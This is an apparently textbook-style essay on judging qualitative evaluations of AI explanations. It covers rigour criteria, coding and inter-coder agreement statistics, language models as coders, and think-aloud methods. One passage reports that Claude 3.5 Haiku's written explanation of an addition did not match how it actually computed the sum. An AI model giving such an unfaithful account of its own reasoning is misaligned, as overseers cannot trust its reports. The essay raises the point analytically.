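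An audit depends on an audit trail, the file of records that lets an outsider retrace the work. University of Connecticut notes on the 1985 book mention six classes of record, including raw data, such as video recordings and field notes, and the condensed notes and working hypotheses that researchers make from the data. A single audit can cover both dependability and confirmability. In a study of explanations, the trail should also include the model version and the exact chart each person saw. Without these, an auditor could not tell whether a clinician misread the chart or correctly read a misleading one.

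An audit can show that the researchers reached their conclusions from the data by a reasonable route, but not that a different team would have taken the same one. There is also surprisingly little evidence that these practices work. Morse (2015), in *Critical Analysis of Strategies for Determining Rigor in Qualitative Inquiry*, calls the criteria a landmark but points out that, decades later, researchers had not critically examined the strategies that go with them. She wants qualitative researchers to go back to the ordinary terms, reliability and validity.

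Guba and Lincoln also came to doubt the four criteria, but for the opposite reason. They thought the criteria followed the conventional ones too closely to suit their philosophy, which holds that there is no objective truth about how people make sense of their experience. They added five "authenticity" criteria. One, fairness, requires a report to consider every competing account, so a study of the bar chart could not present the doctors' view and leave out the nurses'. The other four concern whether the people involved became better informed, understood one another better, were moved to act and had the power to do so. These are reasonable aims, but a study could achieve all of them and still be wrong about the chart.

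### The analyst as the instrument

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke reject coder agreement as the measure of a good analysis. In their method, reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher reads the material repeatedly, labels passages, groups the labels into themes and keeps revising both. The analysis depends on the researcher's own knowledge and position. In *Successful Qualitative Research* (2013) and later work, they argue that a high agreement score mainly shows that the coders learned to code the same way.

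The nurse's remark shows the appeal of the reflexive view. The former ward worker noticed something in it because she had looked after dialysis patients. Training her to apply the engineer's codebook would raise the agreement score by keeping her from using what she knew. On the reflexive view, the team should ask her to explain her reading, look for other passages that bear on it, and record how her background led her to it.

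Braun and Clarke distinguish reflexive thematic analysis from versions that use a fixed codebook or require independent coders to agree, and many researchers use these other versions. An evaluator may use any of them, but one who cites the reflexive version and then offers an agreement score as proof of quality has confused two standards.

The reflexive view gives readers little protection from an analyst who sounds perceptive but is wrong. If an analyst discloses that she once worked on a ward, readers learn that her experience may have shaped the result, but not whether it helped her understand what people said or led her to read her own complaints into their words. To judge that, they need to see enough of the data.

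### "H is for Human" and the replies to it

*H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (Crabtree, 2025) offers criteria to reviewers in human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. A central issue in the paper is how much readers need to see. Crabtree wrote it after a leading HCI journal rejected a study in which he and his colleagues talked to practitioners about the risks of AI, in two one-hour discussions with five people in all. A reviewer found many of the study's points "self-evidently important" but doubted that so few interviews could establish them.

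Crabtree argues that counting human behaviour requires interpreting it first. His main example is the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who compared official suicide rates across Europe and explained them by social forces. Jack Douglas replied in the 1960s that a death enters those statistics only after a coroner, relatives and others have worked out what it meant. Similarly, in a study of explanations, a computer log may record that a nurse "followed" the model's advice even though she had made up her mind before she saw it.

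Crabtree concludes from this that qualitative and quantitative studies deal with different phenomena, so the same standards can't apply to both. But the passage he quotes from Douglas supports a weaker conclusion, that researchers have to settle the social meanings before they try to count anything, which leaves them free to count afterwards.

The article replaces sample sizes and agreement scores with five questions for reviewers:

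1. Does the account of the method show how the researchers dealt with the participants and arrived at their findings?
2. Are the findings "apodictic", meaning self-evident from the data in the paper?
3. Does the study introduce or improve a sensitising concept, an idea that tells other researchers what to look for without strictly defining it?
4. Could the insight be useful beyond the people in the study?
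5. Does the paper make a case for its relevance to HCI?

A very small study can meet this standard. Crabtree mentions "unremarkable computing", an influential idea in HCI that came from two minutes of data. "Looking for a known blind spot" could be a similarly useful concept, even if it came from a single nurse, because other teams could look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

The question about self-evident findings is valuable because readers should be able to see the finding in the data. If a paper claims that nurses look for blind spots and quotes the remark about dialysis, readers can judge whether the remark supports the claim. Lincoln and Guba asked for much the same in 1988.

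However, Crabtree tells reviewers not to think up ways to doubt the results. This is bad advice, because authors choose which data to print. Twelve interviews will usually contain one vivid passage in favour of almost any claim, just as 50 heatmaps will usually contain a few good ones. None of the five questions is about contrary cases. The article even calls it misguided to demand that authors put a participant number beside each quotation. These numbers take little effort to add, and they let readers see whether all the best quotations came from the same two people.

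*Author's response to commentaries on H is for Human* (Crabtree, 29 April 2026) answers commentaries by seven researchers and quotes them on several disputes.

Jeffrey Bardzell doubts there is a problem. He has published dozens of qualitative papers in HCI, and other qualitative researchers have had successful careers there. Crabtree answers that times have changed, and cites a 1992 paper that won an award for its lasting influence despite having no methodology section. Neither has figures. The count by McDonald and colleagues shows that many qualitative papers were published without an agreement score, but it doesn't cover the papers that reviewers rejected.

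Peter Pirolli objects that science progresses when people strenuously doubt a claim and it turns out not to be wrong. Bonnie Nardi adds that if findings were self-evident, there would be no disagreements in the literature. Crabtree replies that doubt needs a reason, because people who doubt everything never finish, and that doubting for its own sake is a form of bad faith. He does say that reviewers may reject a paper if its data do not visibly support its claims, and that a great many of the studies he reviews fail in this way. He is right that doubt has to stop somewhere, but a search for contrary cases does stop once the team has read all twelve transcripts.

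Nardi also wants larger and better-chosen samples before researchers generalise. Crabtree answers with an argument from the sociologist Harvey Sacks. Everyone learns a culture from a small, haphazard part of it, yet can deal with almost anyone else in it, so a few people can reveal a great deal about the whole. Sacks's example is the linguist Benjamin Whorf, who produced a decent grammar of a Native American language by talking to one speaker in New York. The argument is strong for things people must share to get by, such as grammar, but weaker for a bar chart introduced on the ward last spring, since the staff may not have developed a shared way of using it.

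The commentators also disagree about how much researchers should write about themselves. Jennifer Rode wants them to examine their influence at every stage, including the writing. Nardi and Paul Dourish scorn the short statements in which authors list their characteristics, and Crabtree agrees with them. Crabtree wants a practical description of how the researchers worked with the participants. Beyond that, he would stop prescribing methods and let researchers report what worked. He also suggests that authors state how reviewers should assess their research. Evaluators of explanations could easily do this, and the statement would be most convincing if they wrote it before they had any results.

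### Criteria for visualization design studies

Meyer and Dykes reached a similar philosophy but more demanding criteria. They were writing about design studies, in which researchers work with experts in some field to build a visual display for a real problem. A team that developed the sepsis chart together with the ward staff would be doing one. After four years of reading about rigour in the social sciences and design, they proposed that a study should be:

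- **informed**, by existing designs, methods and theory;
- **reflexive**, about how the researchers affected the work and how it affected them;
- **abundant**, in detail, in points of view and in the designs that the team tried;
- **plausible**, in that evidence supports the claims (this has nothing to do with the plausibility of an AI explanation);
- **resonant**, so that other people can learn from it or apply it;
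- **transparent**, so that readers can examine how the researchers got from evidence to claims.

They don't expect one study to meet all six, and say a rigorous study may still not be good. Like Crabtree, they reject reproducibility as a standard, and write that a design study "is not reproducible, nor should it be".

They differ from him on how much evidence is enough. Their motto for abundance is "More is better". They recommend long collaborations and many voices, while he defends studies that last minutes. They admit that they have no threshold and that there is little practical advice on reaching saturation.

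The bigger difference is that Meyer and Dykes want researchers to publish their notes, errors and dead ends, and to let others analyse the underlying evidence differently. This protects readers better than a demand for self-evident findings, because readers can check the passages that the researchers did not quote. Hospitals will often refuse to release interviews in which staff discuss patients, but an outside auditor could read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the quotations are fair.

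### Two questions about an explanation

The choice of standard depends mostly on what the evaluator wants to know. Take first the question "how do clinicians use this explanation?"

Interpretation can be enough to find out how people use an explanation and what that use means to them. People use a chart for a purpose, and an observer who records only their behaviour will often miss it. An eye-tracker could show that the nurse looked at the dialysis bar for two seconds, but not whether she was checking the data, looking for a reason to ignore the model or wondering what the bar meant. She can tell the researchers why she looked, and correct them if they misunderstand.

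The researchers still need to understand what she tells them. Crabtree (2026), in *How to Analyse Interviews*, argues that anyone who has mastered the language can analyse interviews by following the topics that speakers raise, without training in social science. He accepts that an ordinary reader will not understand everything, and this must often be true of hospital talk. The engineer speaks the same language as the nurse and still missed the point about dialysis. People also describe their work from memory in interviews, so the team should watch the chart in use as well.

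Interpretation is not enough to show how common a use is. If four of the 12 clinicians mention blind spots, the team knows that this use exists but has only a very rough idea of how many clinicians across the hospital share it. Interviews also cannot establish whether the chart improves decisions, because the clinicians do not know what they would have decided without it. Estimating how common a use is requires a larger sample, and testing whether the chart improves decisions requires a comparison group. If the team counts coded remarks, it should measure agreement between coders.

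The other question is whether the explanation shows what the model computes. Interpretation alone cannot answer this, however skilled the interpreter, because the answer does not depend on what anyone takes the explanation to mean. If the chart gives blood pressure the longest bar, the team can change the blood pressure in a patient's record and see how far the risk estimate moves. The estimate may hardly move even if all 12 clinicians find the bar sensible.

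None of the standards for judging readings helps with this. Guba and Lincoln propose that groups of 10 to 12 stakeholders discuss their views and negotiate towards a consensus, but a group discussing the bar chart would only be agreeing on how reasonable it looks. Agreement between coders has the same limitation, as does a judgment that the chart is self-evidently right.

The interpretive authors do not really claim otherwise. Crabtree bases his whole case on a difference between the human world and nature, and quotes the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey: "Nature we explain, psychic life we understand." Meyer and Dykes say that controlled studies work well for investigating many computational phenomena, and recommend interpretation for studying people in complicated settings. A model's arithmetic is clearly computational, even when its training data came from people.

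Interpretation is still needed, because someone has to put the computation into words. For example, with the neuron that might detect either doctors or men, a person had to think of both descriptions before anyone could look for a sentence that would tell them apart.

When a language model writes out its reasoning, the text reads like a colleague's account of a decision, and a reader can follow its topics and reasons as they would in an interview. An interpretive analysis may well be accurate about what the text says, but it does not show whether the model worked that way, and the two questions are easy to confuse. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 was easy to follow, but it did not match how the model computed the sum.

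Many evaluations need to answer both questions. Guba and Lincoln warn against mixing philosophies within one study, though they allow any mixture of qualitative and quantitative methods. The warning makes sense if it means that a team should not answer one question with evidence for the other, but it is not a reason to leave either question out. If interviews show that nurses rely on the dialysis bar, and a test shows that the bar does not track the model's behaviour, the hospital has a problem that neither study would have found alone.

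### What replication can mean

People who want measured reliability replicate a study by re-coding its records or repeating the procedure with new participants. If the second result differs from the first by more than chance would explain, they count that against the finding.

Under Lincoln and Guba's criteria, an auditor retraces the original work, and readers decide whether their own setting is similar enough for the finding to be worth trying there. If nurses at a second hospital never looked for blind spots, the finding would have failed to transfer, but it could still be true of the first hospital.

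Reflexive researchers do not expect a second analysis to match the first. Meyer and Dykes say that even the same researcher might not reach the same interpretation twice. Lincoln and Guba say that two people who study one setting at the same time may present it very differently, and that readers should respect both accounts. A second analyst can add what the first one missed. Crabtree goes furthest and says that qualitative research does not require replication, because the knowledge depends on the researchers who produced it. He adds that natural scientists also rarely replicate their results, and do so only when they have a specific reason. Even if this is true, it doesn't make unchecked results more reliable. In his reply to commentators, Crabtree notes with satisfaction that none of them defended reproducibility as a standard for this work.

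On this view, a different account never counts against the first, so no later study can show that the first was wrong. Evaluators can reduce this problem by separating the overall interpretation from the particular claims inside it. "The chart lets nurses keep their authority over the machine" is an interpretation, and another analyst might reasonably describe the same ward in other terms. "Several nurses check the dialysis bar because the model has misjudged dialysis patients before" is a claim about what people said and did, which another analyst can check against the transcripts and another team can check by observing the ward.

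## Coding observations and measuring agreement between coders

To verify a claim such as "several nurses check the dialysis bar", someone has to read the transcripts and decide whether each passage shows a nurse checking the bar. In the following example, the result is a count of these decisions, so the team needs to measure agreement between coders, as McDonald and colleagues advise.

Suppose a model scores chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and a heatmap shows in red the regions that raised the score most. A team wants to know how often doctors misread the heatmap, so it shows 30 doctors ten X-rays each, with heatmaps, and asks them to say aloud how they interpret each image and its heatmap.

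### Cutting the record into units

A unit is the piece of the record that receives a label. Here the team treats everything one doctor says about one X-ray as a unit, which gives 300 units. If each sentence were a unit, a mistake that a doctor repeated in four sentences would be counted four times.

It is best to divide the record into units before anyone starts coding. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues, 2020) also describes studies in which each coder marks their own passages. Two coders can then disagree because one overlooked a passage or because they labelled it differently, and the team needs separate statistics to distinguish these cases. The units should also cover the whole record, including the parts where nothing relevant happens, since deciding that a passage is irrelevant is a judgment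 too.

### Writing the codebook

The team starts with the 50 units from five of the doctors. Two people read them and write down everything that looks like a misunderstanding. For example, a doctor may take deep red to mean severe pneumonia, or a small red patch to mean that the prediction is uncertain. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found a misreading of this kind when they asked hospital staff on which days a forecast was most uncertain. Many pointed to the peak of the shaded band around the forecast instead of its widest part.

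The team then groups its notes into codes and writes an entry for each. Negative examples are important because coders mostly disagree at the edges of a code. A full entry might look like this, with invented remarks:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Code | MISREAD: participant misreads the heatmap |
| Definition | The participant gives the colours a meaning, or draws a conclusion from them, that contradicts the instruction sheet. According to the sheet, red marks the regions that did most to raise the model's pneumonia score. |
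| Unit | Everything one participant says about one X-ray. Apply the code once, however many misreadings the unit contains. |
| Apply it when | The participant takes the colours to show how severe the disease is or how sure the model is, or reads the colour scale backwards. |
| Do not apply it when | The participant understands the colours but disagrees with the model; misjudges the X-ray itself; asks what the colours mean without suggesting an answer (use ASKS); or makes a mistake and corrects it before the next X-ray (use SELF-CORRECTS). |
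| Positive examples | "It's a deeper red than the last one, so this patient is sicker." "There's only a little patch of red, so it isn't sure." |
| Negative examples | "It's gone for the shoulder, and there's nothing in the shoulder." (Disagrees with the model.) "Is red good or bad?" (Asks.) |
| Borderline case | "The pneumonia is here, where it's red." Apply the code if the colour is the participant's only reason for placing the disease there. Do not apply it if the participant also points to something in the X-ray. |
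| Version | 3, dated 14 May. Adds the rule about self-correction. |

The entry depends on the instruction sheet, which told the doctors what red meant. Without that explanation, the team could record how the doctors interpreted the colour but could hardly call any interpretation a misreading.

### Training, testing and coding the rest

The coders practise on the same 50 units, compare their labels and talk about the differences. They can discuss these units freely because the team won't use them to measure agreement.

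For the test, the team draws four X-rays at random for each of the other 25 doctors, which gives 100 units. Each coder labels all 100 alone. The test units need to be representative of the whole record, according to *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the coding software maker ATLAS.ti. A team that tested its codebook only on the most talkative doctors might measure higher agreement than it would get across the whole record.

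If agreement is too low, the coders review the units they disagreed on and rewrite the codebook entries that led to the disagreements. They then need 100 new units to measure agreement again, because their coding of the old ones would partly reflect their memory of what they had decided together. The team has 150 units left, enough for one more full round.

Once agreement is good enough, the coders can divide the remaining units between them. Their understanding of the codes may still diverge, so they should sometimes label the same units again. In *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering*, Díaz, Pérez and colleagues (2021) did this when they selected papers for a literature review. Two researchers judged the same papers until their agreement reached 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha (explained below), then split the rest. At certain points,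 both judged a new batch to check that they still agreed.

Units the coders disagreed on also need a final label. The coders can discuss them, vote, or ask another person to decide, but they should keep a record of their original labels. Díaz and colleagues list what a paper should report: what the coders rated, how many coders rated it, how they worked independently, how they resolved disagreements, what type of scale they used, and a suitable statistic.

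### Cohen's kappa

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of units to which both coders gave the same label. But two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each coder said "yes" as often as they did but chose the items at random. The numerator is the amount by which the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

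Suppose both coders apply MISREAD to 20 of the 100 test units, neither applies it to 60, and each applies it to 10 that the other does not. They agree on 80 units, so p_o is 0.80. Each coder applies the code to 30 units and not to the other 70. By chance, both would apply it to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the units and neither would apply it to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52.

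SELF-CORRECTS is rarer. Both coders apply it to 2 units, neither applies it to 88, and each applies it to 5 that the other leaves out. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each coder applies it to 7 units and omits it from 93, so p_e is 0.0049 + 0.8649, or about 0.87, and kappa is only 0.23.

| | MISREAD | SELF-CORRECTS |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 20 | 2 |
| Both say no | 60 | 88 |
| Only coder A says yes | 10 | 5 |
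| Only coder B says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement (p_o) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance (p_e) | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| When one coder says yes, how often the other does too | 67% | 29% |

Raw agreement is higher for the rare code because both coders can answer "no" for nearly every unit. If one coder answered "no" for all 100 units without reading them and a colleague found seven self-corrections, they would agree on 93 units, more than the two attentive coders did, but their kappa would be 0.

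González-Prieto and colleagues list high agreement with a low kappa as one of the statistic's paradoxes. In this example, though, the low kappa reflects real disagreement, because each coder found seven self-corrections but they mostly marked different ones.

But kappa is unstable for rare codes. If the coders had agreed on four more units, two as yes and two as no, kappa for SELF-CORRECTS would have been 0.54. ATLAS.ti's rule of thumb is that a code should come up often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. We expect nine for MISREAD (100 × 0.09), which is enough, but only about 0.5 for SELF-CORRECTS. The team would need roughly 1,000 units to reach five and has only 300, so it would do better to describe the self-corrections one by one than to report how common they are.

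Another coefficient can rank the two codes in the opposite order. Halpin's *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* discusses several alternatives, including Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is 0.66 for MISREAD and 0.89 for SELF-CORRECTS. The team should therefore choose its coefficient before coding and publish the four counts for each code so that readers can calculate other coefficients.

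### Krippendorff's alpha and the usual thresholds

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines a coefficient based on disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement the team observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For MISREAD, the coders disagreed on 20 of 100 units, so D_o is 0.20. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (60 yeses and 140 noes) differ, which is 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199), or 0.42. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.42, or 0.53 if D_e is not rounded first. Alpha for SELF-CORRECTS is 0.24.

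These values are almost the same as kappa because the two coders said yes equally often. The coefficients differ more when one coder says yes more often than the other. González-Prieto and colleagues give an example in which two researchers decided which of 15 papers to include in a review. One accepted four papers, and the other accepted the same four and five more. Raw agreement was 0.67, kappa 0.39 and alpha 0.34. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate of yeses. Coders with different rates would agree less often by chance, so a difference in their standards raises kappa relative to alpha.

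Alpha is also more flexible than Cohen's kappa, which works for two coders and unordered categories. Alpha allows any number of coders and missing labels, and it can weight disagreements by size. If the team graded misreadings as none, slight or serious, alpha could count "slight" against "serious" as a smaller disagreement than "none" against "serious". For two coders who give every unit a yes or a no, either coefficient will usually do.

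Many teams look for an alpha of at least 0.667 or 0.80. González-Prieto and colleagues, citing Krippendorff, describe these thresholds as a rule of thumb, with 0.667 as the minimum for drawing conclusions and 0.80 as evidence of reliability. At 0.667, coders disagree a third as often as they would by chance, and at 0.80 a fifth as often, but the formula for alpha doesn't determine how much disagreement is acceptable.

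The labels researchers use for kappa values are also conventions. A well-known table by Landis and Koch labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", while UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) labels the same range "moderate".

A better way to judge agreement is to check whether the conclusion holds however the disagreements are resolved. The test units contain 20 misreadings if we count only those that both coders saw, and 40 if we count those that either saw. Either count supports the claim that doctors misread at least one heatmap in ten, but coding this uncertain would make it hard to believe that a new colour scale cut misreadings from 30% to 25%.

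### Agreement in two recent studies

Rollwagen and colleagues built a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a hospital ward will need and suggests changes to the shift plan. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, thought aloud while they used it. Four researchers developed a codebook from the transcripts, and all four independently coded a reserved subset of the interviews.

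The researchers wanted an alpha above 0.67, but the first round of coding gave values from 0.436 to 0.62. They revised the codebook and did no better, with values from 0.420 to 0.546. They then held a joint coding session, simplified the codebook, and had at least two researchers code each remaining interview. They report no alpha for the simplified codebook.

The two failed rounds show that even the people who had developed these codes together could not apply them in the same way. The final codebook, with 15 codes, may work better, but its reliability is unknown. Some of its codes still look hard to tell apart. The example for "pragmatic quality" is a planner who says that being told the program is uncertain is not much use, and the example for "uncertainty communication" is a participant who wonders whether the uncertainty in the forecast is of any use. Coders may give one excerpt several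 codes, so perhaps both codes apply to both remarks, but the definitions don't specify this.

Small differences between the study's counts are therefore less reliable than large ones. Of 44 excerpts about the uncertainty display and its explanatory note, 23 were negative and 5 positive, and reversing that result would take a lot of miscoding.

The main finding, that staff misread the uncertainty band, does not depend on the coding. The researchers also asked participants to name the days with the highest or lowest uncertainty, and scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting for wrong or missing days. Average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.50, compared with 0.94 or higher when participants named the days on which the plan needed changing.

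Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, report much better agreement. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system, and catalogued 60 actions and 12 categories of information. Two of the authors developed the codes and revised them until they could code their selected quotes without conflict. One then coded all 737 quotes, and the other re-coded 160 of them, about 20% from each interview. They report agreement of "83.5% according to Cohen's Kappa".

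Kappa is not a percentage, so the reported figure could mean a kappa of 0.835 or a raw agreement of 83.5%. The difference may be small or very large. If each quote received one of 12 equally common categories, chance agreement would be 1/12, and a raw agreement of 83.5% would give a kappa of 0.82. If the coders instead marked each category as present or absent, a category that each coder found in a tenth of the quotes would have a kappa of only 0.08 at the same raw agreement. Mansi and colleagues do not give the counts needed to tell which measure they used, or say whether the figure covers the actions, the categories or both.

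Read favourably, the agreement figure shows that two people who wrote a set of definitions together can apply them consistently. It does not show whether someone else could do the same from the written definitions, which matters because Mansi and colleagues offer the catalogue as a tool for other developers. Nor does it show that each action was coded reliably, since 160 quotes across 60 actions averages fewer than three per action. The figure also covers only the labels, and a second person who started from the full transcripts might have picked out different quotes.

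### Agreement after discussion

After measuring agreement, Mansi and colleagues discussed the quotes they had coded differently until they reached consensus, then re-coded the whole dataset. This probably improved the labels, as did the joint session in the nurse-scheduling study. But agreement that coders reach through discussion is not evidence that their codebook is reliable.

Suppose the two coders in the heatmap study discuss the 20 units on which they disagreed about MISREAD and settle them all. Their agreement is now 100%, but it would have been however vague the codebook was, because they kept talking until they agreed. The final labels don't show how they reached agreement. One coder may have pointed out something in the transcript that the other had missed, one may have given in to a more senior colleague, or they may have taken turns conceding.

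Independent agreement is informative because each coder relies only on the record, the codebook and their own background. After coders discuss a case, they can also draw on the discussion, which other users of the codebook don't have. The team can make up for this by adding the rule that settled each case to the codebook and testing the new version on fresh units, preferably with a coder who missed the discussions. It can use the consensus labels in its analysis, as long as the agreement it reports is based on the coders' labels from before the discussion.

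Even when coders work independently, their agreement does not show that the labels are right. If both coders in the heatmap study misunderstood the instruction sheet in the same way, they would miss the same misreadings and still get an excellent kappa.

### Language models as coders

Shared mistakes are a bigger worry when the coders are language models. Researchers increasingly use these models to label what people said, because a model can code hundreds of transcripts quickly and can serve as a second coder when the team can't afford to hire one.

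In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o mini code material from education, law, sociology and medicine, with five codes per field and 500 items per code. The copies first worked alone, marking each code as "present", "absent" or "undecidable". They then debated their disagreements for up to three rounds, wrote new labelling rules where they reached agreement, and coded everything again.

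The copies agreed closely with each other, with a kappa above 0.85 for every code, but their accuracy was much weaker. Kim and Mitchell measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a coder applies a code wrongly or misses a place where it belongs. The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaged 0.68.

Suppose 20 of 100 remarks are misreadings, and both copies of the model mark the same 20 remarks, but only six of those are misreadings. Their kappa is 1, but each has an F1 of only 0.30. Kim and Mitchell also ran the initial coding at a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so the high kappa largely measured the model's consistency with itself. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may well be more accurate, but a high kappa between two copies would not show that.

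Surprisingly, coding was more accurate after the copies had debated for longer and left more disagreements unresolved. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing over hard cases reveals the limits of a code, and that models with the same design and training data may otherwise agree too easily. This is a correlation, so we can't conclude that making models argue more would improve their coding.

Kim and Mitchell also found that the models coded more accurately with shorter codebooks, but human coders benefit from exclusions and borderline cases, which make entries longer. The finding may partly reflect that easy codes tend to have short definitions, though Kim and Mitchell tried to allow for this. A reasonable compromise is to give the model one entry at a time, as they did.

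Coding with different models reduces the problem of a model agreeing with itself. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, tried this with 62 people who talked to a chatbot about a big decision, such as whether to change jobs or get a pet. At 232 points in these conversations, the chatbot told people what they had been concentrating on, for example their feelings, and asked why. One researcher sorted the answers into nine categories, and four models from different families then coded the same answers without seeing the researcher's labels.

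Each model agreed with the researcher at a kappa between 0.42 and 0.50. The two pairs of models for which Tarvirdians and colleagues report figures agreed slightly better, at 0.54 and 0.58. The models may have shared mistakes that the researcher did not make, or the researcher may have applied the categories unusually. A second human coder would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Tarvirdians and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have one.

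They say the agreement between models supports the clarity of the codebook, which seems generous for values below 0.6. They also attribute the moderate figures to subtle distinctions, such as that between naming an emotion as the reason and explaining how a personal difficulty leads to the pattern. But their table of disagreements between the researcher and the best-performing model, Mistral Small, which covers 199 answers, shows that a different pair of categories was confused more often. The researcher and the model swapped "deliberate prioritisation" (the person chose what to focus on) and "decision nature" (the situation called for it) 17 times, compared with nine times for the two emotional categories.

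The researcher put 61 of the 199 answers under deliberate prioritisation, and Mistral Small put 77 there. The broad conclusion that people have many different reasons for the same pattern holds with either set of labels, but these disagreements make the exact percentages for each reason much less certain.

Agreement between models is weak evidence of their accuracy because it also depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose two models each give the right yes-or-no label to 80% of units. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the units. If they mislabel the same units, they agree on 100%, although each is still 80% accurate.

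Even models from different companies are likely to make similar mistakes, because they have learned from much of the same text and receive the same codebook and transcript. In the heatmap study, a doctor might point at the screen and say, "That's why it's red there." A person watching the video can see where the doctor pointed, but models that receive only the transcript have to guess, and may well make the same guess. Two engineers from the same laboratory can also share blind spots, so it helps to choose human coders with different backgrounds.

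Before using a model to code, the team should have two people independently code the 100 test units and compare the model's labels with theirs, one code at a time. If the model agrees with each person on MISREAD about as well as they agree with each other, it is no less reliable than a second person, though their kappa of 0.52 is a low standard. Similar agreement on SELF-CORRECTS would be even weaker evidence of reliability, because the two people don't agree on which units belong under that code.

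## Think-aloud studies of explanations and whether they replicate

The team asked the 30 doctors to say aloud how they interpreted each X-ray and its heatmap, and this request partly shaped what they said. A doctor who would normally have glanced at the red patch and moved on now had to come up with an interpretation. She may have voiced a misreading she would never have made at work, or noticed and corrected one she would have made.

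In a think-aloud protocol, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task, without explaining it to anyone, and researchers analyse the record. Psychologists developed the procedure to study how people solve problems. Since the early 1980s, designers have used a looser version in usability testing, where people try out a website or program and an evaluator looks for where they get stuck. Most of the evidence on whether think-aloud studies replicate comes from psychology and usability testing, and very little from studies of AI explanations.

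### What people can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the standard account, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds only about four familiar items at once. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can say "315" (7 × 45) because they have to remember it while they work out the rest. They can't say how they recognised the figure 7, because recognition takes a fraction of a second and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. Practice makes more of a task automatic in this way.

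In the heatmap study, an experienced radiologist may recognise pneumonia at a glance and have few steps to report. She may have used the heatmap even if she never mentions it.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speech:

- At Level 1, people say something that is already in their mind as words or numbers, such as "315".
- At Level 2, they put something non-verbal into words, as when a doctor looks at a shape and says "that white bit at the bottom".
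- At Level 3, they report something they would not otherwise have attended to, such as a reason, or they sift their thoughts for the kind the researcher wants.

Their theory predicts that speech at Levels 1 and 2 may slow people down but will not change the course of their thinking. It predicts that speech at Level 3 will change it, because people have to find or invent new information before they can report it.

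### Why prompts should be neutral

A doctor who is asked "Did you use the heatmap?" can say yes without remembering anything about what she did. Her answer is better evidence if the researcher asks what she used and she names the heatmap. A remark she makes while working, such as "it's red down there, let me look again", is better still. Ericsson and Simon rank the same three kinds of evidence in this order, from weakest to strongest, for subgoals, the intermediate targets people set themselves when they solve a problem. They add that a pointed question can act as a hint. After being asked about the heatmap, the doctor knows that it matters and may look at the next one more carefully.

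"Why" questions are worse, because people often have no direct access to their reasons. Ericsson and Simon cite experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people who explained their behaviour afterwards were no better than onlookers at identifying what had influenced it.

Studies of explanations have another reason to avoid such questions. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, describe an experiment in which students prompted to explain material to themselves understood and remembered it better than a control group. A doctor who has to explain a heatmap to a researcher may likewise understand it better than one who only uses it, in which case the study would overstate how clear the heatmap is.

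Usability evaluators often ask participants to explain their actions. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) gives the example "John, could you tell us why you pressed the enter key?" Hertzum calls this relaxed thinking aloud. In classic thinking aloud, the evaluator says only "keep talking". Evaluators want to hear reasons and feelings, and participants tend to volunteer them even when nobody asks, because they know the test is about the product. Relaxed thinking aloud is a sensible way to find out what confuses people, but a poor basis for claims about how they would use an explanation when nobody is questioning them.

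### Speaking during the task or recalling it afterwards

Participants can also work in silence and describe their thoughts afterward. Speaking then can't interfere with the task, but they have to rely on memory. Ericsson and Simon expect good reports if the task was short and the researcher asks immediately. After a long series of similar tasks, people confuse them. If the researcher then asks how they did the tasks in general, they may describe how they think people should do them.

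Usability testing offers some encouraging evidence about recall. Hertzum describes a study that compared what users remembered with a recording of their eye movements. In 88% of cases, the part of the screen that users mentioned matched the recording. In 9% they put it in the wrong place in the sequence, and in 3% they mentioned something they had never looked at. These results show that people remember fairly well where they looked, but they provide less evidence about whether people remember how they interpreted what they saw.

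Hertzum also combined 29 papers that directly compared the two methods in usability tests. People who spoke during the task took longer over it, but their sessions were shorter overall. Those who spoke afterwards offered more explanations, problem descriptions and design suggestions, but they probably found the evaluator's presence more disturbing. The extra material can be useful in a study of explanations, but some of it will be reasons that people thought of only when they looked back.

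### Whether speaking changes performance

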